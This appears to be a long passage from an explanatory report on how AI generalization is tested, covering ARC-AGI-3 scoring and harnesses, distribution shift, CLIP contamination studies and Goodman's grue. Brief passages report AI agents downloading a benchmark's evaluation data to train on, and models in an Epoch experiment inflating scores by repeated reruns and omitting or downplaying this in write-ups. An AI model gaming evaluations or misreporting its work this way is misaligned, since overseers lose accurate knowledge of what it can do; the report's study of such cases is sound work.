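This second check is a practical use of program length, the quantity in Chollet's formula, but it is very lenient. If the shortest solutions to two games were each 100 lines long, the pair would fail only if a joint program fit into 100 lines, meaning the second game needed no new code. Two games whose solutions shared 90 lines would pass, because the joint program would have 110. The check can rule out near-copies, but not games that reuse most of each other's ideas.

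### Scoring by moves

ARC-AGI-3 measures *action efficiency*, or how few moves a player needs to complete an unfamiliar game, compared with people playing it for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and an AI system takes *a* moves, its score for the level is

S = [min(1.15, *h*/*a*)]².

A system that takes twice as many moves as the baseline earns (1/2)², or 25 percent, of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1 percent. Only actions that affect the game count as moves, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

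The cap stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. The printed equation caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow a score of 132 percent, but the paper's text gives the maximum for a level as 115 percent. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, applies the cap after squaring, which agrees with the text.

Later levels count more toward a game's score. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A second cap limits the score to the weighted share of levels completed, so a system that finishes only the first four levels can score at most 10/15, or 67 percent, however efficient it was.

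To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level. A model that finishes a level therefore earns at least 4 percent of the credit for it. At launch in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. The levels it finished must have carried no more than about an eighth of the total weight, so its low score came mostly from levels it didn't finish rather than from inefficiency on the ones it did.

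### Who the human baseline is

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation tested members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. Participants played each game once, without instructions. They received about $130 for taking part and $5 for each game they completed.

The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. When the number of people is even, the foundation uses the higher of the two middle counts. It originally used the second-best player's count, but found that one lucky early choice could set a standard that others had no chance of meeting. This change and a rise in the cap on a level's score from 100 to 115 percent together added only about half a percentage point to scores.

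The median excludes people who gave up or ran out of time, so the baseline describes successful players rather than typical ones. The difference grows as more people drop out during a game. In the public game KA59, three of ten players reached the end, and the baseline for the last level comes from the second-fastest of those three.

The foundation says that people can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two of about ten testers completed each game on their first attempt, not that one person could complete them all. ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games add up to 342 attempts, of which 145, or 42 percent, ended in a complete solution. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. OpenAI (2026), in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, estimates from the same records that the average tester would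 have scored 48 percent.

The grid tasks show a similar gap between what a group and an individual can solve. *H-ARC* (2024) tested 1,729 people recruited online on ARC-AGI-1 tasks, with three attempts at each. They solved 64.2 percent of the evaluation tasks on average, but 98.8 percent of all the tasks were solved by at least one person. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the two people who checked the private tasks had scored 97 and 98 percent.

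The online critic momom2 calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and "<1% AI solved" close to "p-hacking", or choosing an analysis to get a desired result. The figures do measure different things, since the first is the share of games that at least one person in a small group could finish and the second is an average of squared efficiencies. A fairer contrast for March would have been about 48 percent for the average person and under 1 percent for the best model, though the 48 percent comes from the easier public games. The gap is still very large in this comparison, but the original choice of statistics exaggerated it.

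Nobody paid the testers to use fewer moves, and some may have played carelessly once they understood a level. The models aren't told that their moves count either, as OpenAI points out. Both groups might do better if the examiners explained the scoring.

### How other priors get in

A developer can't train a model on the private tasks, but can train it on millions of similar ones. In the method that the *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes, a model invents new grid tasks and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After enough rounds, the practice tasks cover the range of possible tasks so densely that a private task contains little that is new. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this knowledge-dependent overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises particular examples and fails on new ones, whereas this model solves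 new ones because it knows so much about that kind of puzzle. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how it would cope with another kind.

The foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. Its main example comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received grids as integers, with no mention of ARC and no key to the colours, yet its reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC's colour code. This is good evidence that Gemini had seen a lot of ARC material, but weaker evidence of overfitting, because the public tasks had been online for years and anyone who had studied them would know the code. The foundation doesn't report how much this familiarity raised the score.

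Some developers have been open about training their systems for the test. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, and 87.5 percent with far more computing. Chollet said in an announcement quoted by Willison (2024) that OpenAI had trained the model on the public training set. The winners of the 2025 contest trained a fairly small language model on synthetic puzzles, and it scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

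Networks trained without any text also have priors, which their designers build in. CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu introduced in 2025, has only about 76,000 weights. For each puzzle, it starts from random values and learns from that puzzle alone by looking for the most compact description of it. It solved about 20 percent of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks. Liao and Gu designed it to treat colours as interchangeable and to respond in the same way when a grid is rotated or reflected. These symmetries encode knowledge about both space and how people write ARC puzzles, in which the particular colours usually don't matter.

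The Tiny Recursive Model, whose paper won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, has 7 million weights and improves its answer over many small steps. It solved about 45 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 8 percent of those in ARC-AGI-2. It learns the puzzles' symmetries from data instead of having them built into its design. Its creator, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, put them in the data by recolouring, rotating and reflecting ARC puzzles to make many extra copies. The model therefore learns from training what another network can have built in, just as image networks can either learn edge filters or be designed with them.

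In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports almost the same score for a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half. He says that the training puzzles contain every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles. If so, a network can learn the required core knowledge from ARC's public training set, which makes that set a source of priors.

Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, went furthest in building in knowledge by hand. Their program has no neural network. It searches for rules using pattern-matchers based on core knowledge, and it solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks with about 30 seconds of computing per task. In Chollet's terms, much of that score comes from priors (P), though the program still has to find a separate rule for every task.

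The way a game is presented can favour people over models. People see coloured shapes on a screen, while most models receive the same grid as a list of up to 4,096 integers and have to reconstruct the edges, objects and enclosed spaces that a person's visual system finds without effort. Banwait tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of LS20, for which the human baseline is about ten moves. Given integers, the model failed after 200 to 300 moves. Given a picture, it needed 12 to 24 moves, and it needed 6 when it also had a description of the layout and could write its own search code.

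Banwait concludes that perception, not planning, limits models on ARC-AGI-3, but this is based on a single trial of one model on one level, and the last version also helped the model with planning. The foundation had already argued the opposite, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game when researchers changed only the software around it. Later models have completed nearly every game from text. The format probably handicapped weaker models more than stronger ones, so the early gap between people and machines was partly due to how well their priors suited the display.

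### The rise in scores during 2026

A *harness* is the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. At launch, the foundation gave every model the same minimal harness and no tools. It argued that a general intelligence wouldn't need special help with a new task, and that scores from a harness built for these games would partly measure its builders' intelligence. It had some evidence for this. One harness, developed using three of the public games, raised Opus 4.6's score to 97.1 percent on one game but left it at zero on another.

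OpenAI objected in July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent on the leaderboard. Its researchers looked at the games and found that the harness was erasing the model's memory in two ways, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most about 42 screens.

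OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted settings of this kind as fair if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and are available to every customer. The Decoder also reports a score of 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5 and treats OpenAI's 38.3 percent as beating it, but OpenAI's score comes from the public games, which are easier than those on the leaderboard.

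In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for both kinds of harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which carries forward notes the model selects, and 99.9 percent with the provider's harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The table includes later results from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
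|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

Astra scored 98.6 percent in a run with the provider's harness. In that run, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a leading model has understood a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to still need fewer moves even after AI systems could finish the games.

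Astra's results also support OpenAI's explanation of the earlier scores. With the standard harness, Astra scored from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, depending heavily on how much it reasoned before each move. With the provider's harness, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent, even with no extended reasoning. Apparently, a model that keeps what it has already worked out has much less to work out on each turn.

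The provider's harness seems better for comparing models with people, because people remember their thoughts from one move to the next, and no one would test human learning by erasing them after every move. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models from different companies, since it tests them all the same way. ARC Prize now reports results from both.

Scores from harnesses that supply more than memory are harder to interpret. *Schema* describes a harness in which a model writes a program that predicts what each move will do, checks the program against everything it has seen, and uses it to search for a route before making a move. On the public games, this raised Claude Fable 5's score from 58.7 percent with an ordinary coding harness to 99.2 percent. Zeng and colleagues also used the harness on two other benchmarks, so it isn't specific to ARC. But the human testers had no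 programming tools, and the score reflects the harness as well as the model.

Scores in the contest, whose entrants must run their systems offline on limited hardware, rose almost as quickly. Banwait reports that the first milestone winner on ARC-AGI-3 scored 1.21 percent at the end of June. In the December results that Faisal reports, Tufa Labs won with 72.56 percent. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25 percent on its private tasks, up from 24.03 percent a year earlier, and three other teams passed 85 percent. A network of 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard. A system can therefore solve a good share of the grid tasks without pretraining on text, although the best systems still do far better.

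*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems, which scored 87.22 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. The system is built around an open language model. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, it tests its guesses with short bursts of moves and saves confirmed rules, rejected rules and useful code to files. Its weights don't change in response to the test games, so whatever it learns about a game is in those files and the model's current context. However, for one of the selected entries in each contest, Frieder had further trained the model on records of its own earlier work.

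### What a low number of moves shows

Each move gives the player a new observation, so the number of moves is a reasonable stand-in for experience if learning starts at the first screen. It corresponds roughly to E in Chollet's formula. The score has no equivalent of P, so Astra's pretraining and any later training on games don't lower its score, just as what a person learned in childhood doesn't lower theirs. Chollet's 2019 rule would have excluded systems with broader priors, but the foundation now tests them and tries to exclude only those specially prepared for the test.

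Moves are also an imperfect measure of E, because players use them both to learn the rules and to carry out a plan. In one of Zeng and colleagues' experiments, a model without the planning tool reached the fifth level of LS20 with a program that had correctly predicted all 252 of its previous moves. It then took 233 moves to finish the level, while a model with the tool took 65. The slower model understood the game's mechanics well and was mainly worse at finding a route, but the formula would give it about one-thirteenth of the other model's credit, assuming neither reached the cap. Some of Astra's advantage over people could also come from calculating shorter routes once it knew the rules.

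Even so, Astra probably learned the rules of each game while playing. The best evidence is how much it depended on memory. At the same level of reasoning effort, it scored 54.8 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the provider's. Its weights, and therefore everything it had learned in training, were the same in both cases. If training had already supplied the rules, losing its earlier reasoning under the standard harness should have mattered much less. Some of what it lost may have been unfinished plans rather than knowledge of the rules, but it clearly needed information that it could get only from the game it was playing.

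The private games also make simple recall unlikely. In a related test, *Continual-ARC* (2026) let Kimi K3.1 Pro keep what it had learned from a series of ARC tasks. Compared with starting afresh, this reduced the effort it needed by 37 percent on ARC-AGI-2 material it had seen and by 13 percent on seen ARC-AGI-3 material. It made no difference on held-out tests from either benchmark. Experience with some tasks therefore didn't help with others, at least when the model stored it as notes or similar records. Retraining the model on thousands of similar tasks, which the study didn't do, could have a much larger effect.

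The adult testers also had decades of experience with objects, machines and probably games, which makes the comparison with Astra less lopsided. If their first attempt at a new game counts as a test of learning, it would be inconsistent to dismiss Astra's only because Astra had prior experience.

Even so, priors could explain why so few moves were enough. The games come from one studio, whose designers worked from one list of permitted ideas and used familiar elements such as mazes, mirrors, switches and energy gauges. The check on novelty allowed different games to share most of these elements. A model trained on a lot of writing about games, and on the code of many games, could start with a good idea of what a designer is likely to do. It would then need only a few moves to tell which of the likely rules applied.

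People depend on priors in the same way, as Dubey and colleagues showed with redrawn platform games. A learner whose priors fit the games better than an ordinary adult's could therefore beat the human baseline without a better method of learning.

The timing of the rise in scores is also consistent with targeted practice. A preview made the games' format public in July 2025, and any developer could have produced similar games for training. Zeng and colleagues note that models whose training data ends before the full release have scored at most 30 percent with the basic harness. Newer models are stronger in general, so this doesn't show that practice raised their scores, and ARC Prize reports no evidence that OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. But it tests such models through their developers' servers and can't inspect how they were trained.

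The two explanations are compatible, since good priors help make fast learning possible. Astra's result is evidence that a pretrained model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar small game from about as few observations as a successful adult, or fewer. It doesn't support the claim that the model learns more efficiently than people do from an equal start, because nobody has measured or matched their priors.

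Existing data could remove some of the uncertainty. The foundation estimates the fewest moves that a player who already knew the rules would need in its games. Subtracting that number from each player's total would give a rough count of the moves spent on exploring and on inefficient routes, and replays could help separate the two. Testing the role of priors would require new games in which familiar elements behave in unfamiliar ways, such as a gauge that the player must empty to win. If Astra relies on knowing what designers usually do, its move count should increase by a larger factor than that of people playing the same altered games.

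## What makes a test out of distribution

Test cases are *out of distribution* for a system if they differ in kind or frequency from those it was trained on. A game may be out of distribution for one model but not for another that learned from similar games. The term comes from statistics, which treats training cases and test cases as random draws from two probability distributions.

Let *x* be an input, such as a photograph, and *y* its correct label, such as "dog". A given pair of input and label turns up with probability p(*x*, *y*) in training and q(*x*, *y*) in the test. *Distribution shift* means that p and q differ. Each is a product of two parts:

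p(*x*, *y*) = p(*x*) · p(*y* | *x*).

Here p(*x*) is how often an input occurs, and p(*y* | *x*) is the rule linking inputs to labels. The rule is a probability because real labels contain errors and can depend on factors missing from the input, as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) explains.

| What changes | Exact meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Some inputs have p(*x*) = 0 but q(*x*) > 0 | A network that learned only from daytime photos has to work at night |
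| Frequencies | The same inputs or labels occur, but more or less often | Night photos go from 5 percent of the total to half |
| Combinations | Every part occurred in training, but never together | A network has seen photos of dogs and sketches of cats, and the test is a sketch of a dog |
| The rule | The same input now has a different label | A story that is local news for one newspaper is world news for another |

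Most papers use *covariate shift* for any change in the inputs or their frequencies that doesn't change the rule, and *concept shift* for a change in the rule. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates covariate shift with day and night images, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the newspaper example of concept shift. A new combination is technically a new input, but a learner can prepare for it by learning the parts separately.

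A change in how often familiar kinds of cases occur can be enough to lower a score. Suppose a network gets 2 percent of daytime photos wrong and 20 percent of night photos. Its overall error rate is 2.9 percent when one photo in twenty was taken at night, and 11 percent when half were. An engineer who knows the new mix can predict this change, or prepare for it by weighting each training case by q(*x*)/p(*x*), its frequency in the new mix divided by its frequency in training. If p(*x*) is zero, the ratio is undefined and the training data contain no such cases to weight.

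The best answer for the same input can change when the labels become more or less common. Suppose 90 percent of people with flu have a fever, as do 10 percent of everyone else. When 1 percent of the population has flu, a person with a fever has about an 8 percent chance of having it. In an outbreak that affects 20 percent, the chance is 69 percent, although flu causes fever as often as before. Some papers call this *prior probability shift*, where "prior" means only how common each label is.

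The hardest case is a change in the rule that relates inputs to labels. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that no learner can cope with arbitrary changes of this kind. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives an extreme example where the probabilities of two possible labels are swapped for every input, so the learner now gets wrong whatever it got right in training. A test with a changed rule is therefore fair only if the system receives some evidence of the new rule, as a player of an ARC-AGI-3 game does after each move.

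### One test, two training histories

ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled images, was the main training set in computer vision for several years. Nearly all its images are photographs, so researchers built test sets from other kinds of image to be out of distribution for networks trained on it. ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of the same kinds of object, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions.

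CLIP, an OpenAI model, did far better on these tests than ImageNet networks did. It had learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet, where sketches and cartoons are common, so its scores may not show that it could generalize to new styles, though many researchers took them as a sign that it could.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for near copies of test images in LAION-400M, a public collection that other researchers had used to train their own version of CLIP. LAION-400M contained near copies of 3.1 percent of the ImageNet-Sketch images, while ImageNet's training set contained near copies of only 0.04 percent. For ImageNet's ordinary test photos, the figures were 0.14 percent in LAION-400M and 2.67 percent in ImageNet's training set. So for a model trained on LAION-400M,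 the test meant to be unfamiliar overlapped more with the training data than the ordinary test did.

CLIP scored higher on sketches that had close matches in LAION. It correctly labelled 35 percent of the sketches with no similar image there and up to 69 percent of those with a duplicate. This doesn't prove that the matches helped, because sketches of common subjects may be both easier to recognise and more likely to have a match. The researchers therefore removed the similar images and retrained CLIP from scratch.

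They began with about 200 million images from LAION, with its internal duplicates removed, and ImageNet. To measure similarity, they used another CLIP model, which turns each image into a list of numbers, or vector. Two images count as similar if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was even more similar to the test image. This left a training set much larger than ImageNet but no closer to the test images.

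| Images removed from the training data | Number removed | Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch | Accuracy on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Those too similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Those too similar to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Those too similar to any of six tests | 12.4 million | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Accuracy fell only slightly. An ImageNet network that matched this CLIP model on ordinary photos would be expected to label about 14 percent of the sketches correctly, but CLIP labeled 44.8 percent correctly. Near copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

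However, the deletions left many sketches in the data. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats and chairs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 6.4 percent of the images in the most heavily pruned set were still renditions. The paper distinguishes *sample contamination*, where the training data contain copies of test items, from *domain contamination*, where the data contain other items of the same type.

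To remove the whole style, they labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, depending mainly on whether the image kept fine textures such as fur. Classifiers trained on these labels picked out 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed images in the wrong style from the tests. Then they trained CLIP on several sets of 57 million images each.

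| Training set | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and made little difference to accuracy on natural images. This comparison is better than the one with the random sample, which also contained many ambiguous images. The relative loss on renditions stayed about the same when the researchers compared natural images with random samples at sizes from 4 million to 57 million images. They expect the loss to persist in larger collections but couldn't test that.

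The network did learn something about renditions from natural images. An accuracy of 17.8 percent is far better than guessing among hundreds of categories, and networks that started with more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given score. But the filter was correct on only about 98 percent of a validation sample, so about a million of the 57 million "natural" images may have been something else. With no renditions at all in training, the score might have been even lower.

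Mayilvahanan and colleagues' two results are compatible, although they present the later one as a challenge to the earlier one. CLIP can recognise a sketched dog without having seen a very similar sketch, but it does much worse if it has seen hardly any sketches. Removing close matches from the training data made ImageNet-Sketch something like a test of new combinations. It became a test of new inputs only when the researchers removed the style as well.

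### Why web-scale training data make this hard to establish

These experiments required public training data and models small enough to train repeatedly. Training each model took several days on four or eight chips. Companies rarely publish the training data of their leading models, and an outsider can't afford to retrain one with a particular kind of text removed.

Even with full access, someone has to decide what belongs to the domain under test. The 2023 study raises the question of whether a photograph of a tattoo, or of a mug with a small drawing on it, counts as a sketch. Some tests may have no domain to remove. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of photographs that researchers selected because a particular ImageNet network misclassified them, and these photographs may share no subject or style.

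Evaluators therefore rely on partial checks. One is to keep the test private, as ARC Prize does with most of its games. This alone can't ensure developer-aware generalization, because developers can still prepare a model with similar tasks. Domain contamination can also happen without any intention to prepare, as when CLIP trained on sketches that people had put on the internet for other reasons.

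Another check is to write the tasks after a model's training cutoff. The questions then can't be in its training data, but everything needed to answer them may be, since a new exam question often calls for a known method. The check is also temporary, because the next model's training data may include the published tasks and their solutions.

An evaluator can also alter a familiar problem so that a memorised answer no longer works. The 2025 chess study by Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár did this by adding pieces to the board. The network's ability to make legal moves apparently carried over better than its ability to choose good ones.

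Performance can also drop on altered problems because the alteration made them harder. A control can help check for this, such as the inexperienced learning agent that Dubey and colleagues ran on their redrawn games. Conversely, a model may do well on an altered problem because its training included many alterations of the same sort.

Searching the training data for test items is the most direct check, but it finds only items that meet its definition of a match. The search for near copies in LAION flagged 3.1 percent of ImageNet-Sketch, but it did not show that renditions made up at least 7.9 percent of the deduplicated collection. Similarly, a search for exact wording would miss a maths problem that had been translated or rewritten with different names.

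A system can also gain access to the answers during the test. *ImportAI 449*, an issue of a newsletter about AI research, describes this happening in PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which AI agents try to improve other models through further training. Some agents downloaded the benchmark's evaluation data and trained the models on it. The resulting score would have been meaningless even if the agents' original training data had contained no test data.

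### A training method that two models already knew

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI to find out whether AI systems could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The experiment depended on when each model's training data ended. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not been trained on the paper that introduced SDPO.

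Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. Epoch measured success as a share of SDPO's improvement over the existing method. On a generous count, Sol achieved 35 percent of that improvement, apparently by copying older methods it had access to. But its method made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods after similar training time and excluded gains from outside the task's scope, the figure was 15 percent.

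Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by chance. Their records show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

While Epoch was preparing the results, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Fable 5.1. The training data of both models probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorised its details. Astra achieved the highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It had searched the starting code for the name "SDPO" but never mentioned SDPO when presenting its work. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither model matched the paper's result.

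Sol and Astra had the same assignment, but only Sol had to find an idea it hadn't seen. Astra's higher score is therefore poor evidence that newer models are better at inventing methods. The scores alone don't show whether the difference came from remembering the paper, better engineering, or both.

Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. This is a cleaner comparison, because the model stayed the same and only its information changed. Fable 5 still didn't match the published result, so lacking the idea can't have been the only reason it failed originally. It also had trouble carrying the idea out. The experiment used just one human method as the target, so it can't show how often a model would fail for either reason.

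### Green, grue and the next number

If a test lies outside the range of the training data, the data alone can't determine the right answer. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, such as the start of 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then.

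An emerald is "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2050, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue, so the hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the observations equally well. They disagree only about emeralds first examined from 2050 onward. If all emeralds are grue, those later ones have been blue all along, so no emerald has to change colour.

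In the language of distribution shift, the date of examination is part of the input, and p(*x*) is zero for every date in the test. More emeralds from before 2050 don't help. Both hypotheses predict each of those observations with certainty, so Bayes' rule gives

P(green | data) / P(grue | data) = P(green) / P(grue).

Someone who begins with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of green will still have those odds after seeing a million emeralds, so the preference comes entirely from the prior.

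Goodman argued that "grue" can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a date. He defined a companion word, "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise, so for them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a date. Goodman thought people rightly prefer "green" because they have used it successfully in many past predictions, which makes the preference depend on the history of a language.

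Number sequences have the same ambiguity, and the competing rule doesn't have to be contrived. In the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, the obvious next number is 32, because each number is double the one before. But suppose someone puts *n* points on a circle, joins every pair with a straight line, and counts the regions inside. If no three lines cross at one point, one to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, and six points give 31. The number of regions is

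*n*(*n*−1)(*n*−2)(*n*−3)/24 + *n*(*n*−1)/2 + 1.

A test that accepts only 32 therefore measures both the ability to find a rule that fits and whether the system shares the designer's expectation about which rule a person would have in mind. A mathematician who answers 31 has used the data just as well. Designers can reduce this problem by giving more examples, saying what the numbers count or, as ARC's designers do, listing the kinds of ideas their rules may use.

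The CLIP experiments contain a similar ambiguity. Dogs in photographs have both an outline and fur, so a network can learn to recognise either. A pencil sketch keeps the outline but not the fur. Machines often rely on texture, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues note, while people readily interpret sketches. The training photos don't determine whether a drawing of a dog should count as "dog", so a network that relies on fur and rejects the sketch is still consistent with them. Similarly, training examples can fail to determine which of several goals a system should pursue.

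Some continuations are still better than others for reasons other than human taste, such as simplicity. Doubling is a shorter rule than the formula for regions, and Goldblum and colleagues found that a preference for short rules works well on real data. But simplicity depends partly on the language used to express the rules. For someone who grew up with the word "grue", "all emeralds are grue" is the shorter statement. The choice of language matters most when two rules are close in length, as doubling and the regions formula are.

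Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, relies on facts about the world instead. Gems of the same type generally have the same physical properties, including colour, and there is no such regularity for grue. This is a reason to prefer the green hypothesis to the grue one. An opponent could translate this fact, and the rest of science, into grue-like terms. Norton replies that the two complete descriptions would then probably describe the same world, as inches and centimetres can describe the same table, so there would be no rival hypotheses to choose between.

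He accepts that the fact about gems rests on generalizations from chemistry and the study of gems. So the preference for green still comes from a prior, but a great deal of experience from outside the emerald sample supports that prior. Norton recounts a related warning from William Stanley Jevons, who in 1874 gave examples of number patterns that hold for a long time and then fail. A pattern's simplicity and past success make it reasonable to expect the pattern to continue, but they don't guarantee that it will.

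Knowing what causes what can help us predict which parts of a pattern are likely to survive a shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking them to the labels doesn't. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this as the natural assumption when the inputs cause the labels. An emerald's colour is caused by its chemical make-up, not by the date on which someone examines it, so a rule based on chemistry should still work in 2050. In the flu example, the label (flu) causes the input (fever). During an outbreak, the share of flu patients with a fever stays the same, but the chance that a fever means flu goes up.

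People can check the prediction about emeralds by examining new ones after 2050 begins. Those observations will confirm or refute a system's prior that the emeralds will be green, whatever the test designer thinks. Observation can't show that 32 is the right continuation of a bare list of numbers, or that a drawing of a dog should be labeled "dog". Those answers depend on what people mean, so a system needs some knowledge of people to give them.

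## What a fair comparison of people and machines must hold equal

A system that continues 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with 31 fails a test that expects 32, even if it is very good at finding rules. In such cases, psychologists distinguish *competence* (what a system knows or can do) from *performance* (what it does on a particular occasion). Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction, and so risk mistaking a difference in test conditions for a difference in ability.

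The distinction between what someone knows and how they perform comes from linguistics. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" normally knows the past tense of "swim". Developmental psychologists use the distinction too. Babies look longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests they know something about gravity, so they may drop their toys just because they have poor control of their hands.

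Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure to learn grammar is better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than their failure to speak.

Firestone describes similar corrections to comparisons of image recognition. Changes too small for people to notice can make a network label a picture of a cat "dog". When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of several networks, the changes needed to fool them became visible, and people who saw the pictures briefly also answered "dog". In another case, networks gave an abstract pattern of stripes the seemingly absurd label "crossword puzzle", but they had to pick from a fixed list, and people who had to pick from the same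 list agreed with them more often than chance. Other differences remained. Nine convolutional networks of the time could learn to tell whether one shape enclosed another, but did little better than guessing when asked whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial.

Success can also mislead. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) describes a test that uses pairs of nested sentences with identical grammar. One sentence in each pair is plausible, for example about a dog chasing a cat, and the other is not. A model can answer questions about the plausible sentence from general knowledge, without working out who did what. The six models tested did worse on the implausible sentences, and the gap grew as the nesting deepened.

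Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers look for shortcuts that could explain a language model's successes but rarely look for obstacles that could explain its failures. They also object to dismissing a model's method just because it differs from the one people use. A network that has learned a general procedure for addition, and not just a table of memorised sums, can add even if people do it differently.

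Test conditions can be used to excuse any failure, though. They should count as an explanation only if removing the supposed obstacle changes the result.

### Practice for people, none for models

A dispute about grammar shows how much this can matter. "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red" contains two subject-verb pairs, one inside the other. A reader has to match "man" with "holds" and "keys" with "are", and ignore the nouns in between.

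In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021), Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2 on sentences like this. They cut each sentence off before a verb and checked whether the model gave the correct form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one. Without "near the cabinet", the largest model made almost no errors. With the phrase included, all four models fell below chance on the inner verb in one arrangement, where the singular "man" stood between two plural nouns. People in an earlier experiment also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but they still did better than chance on it.

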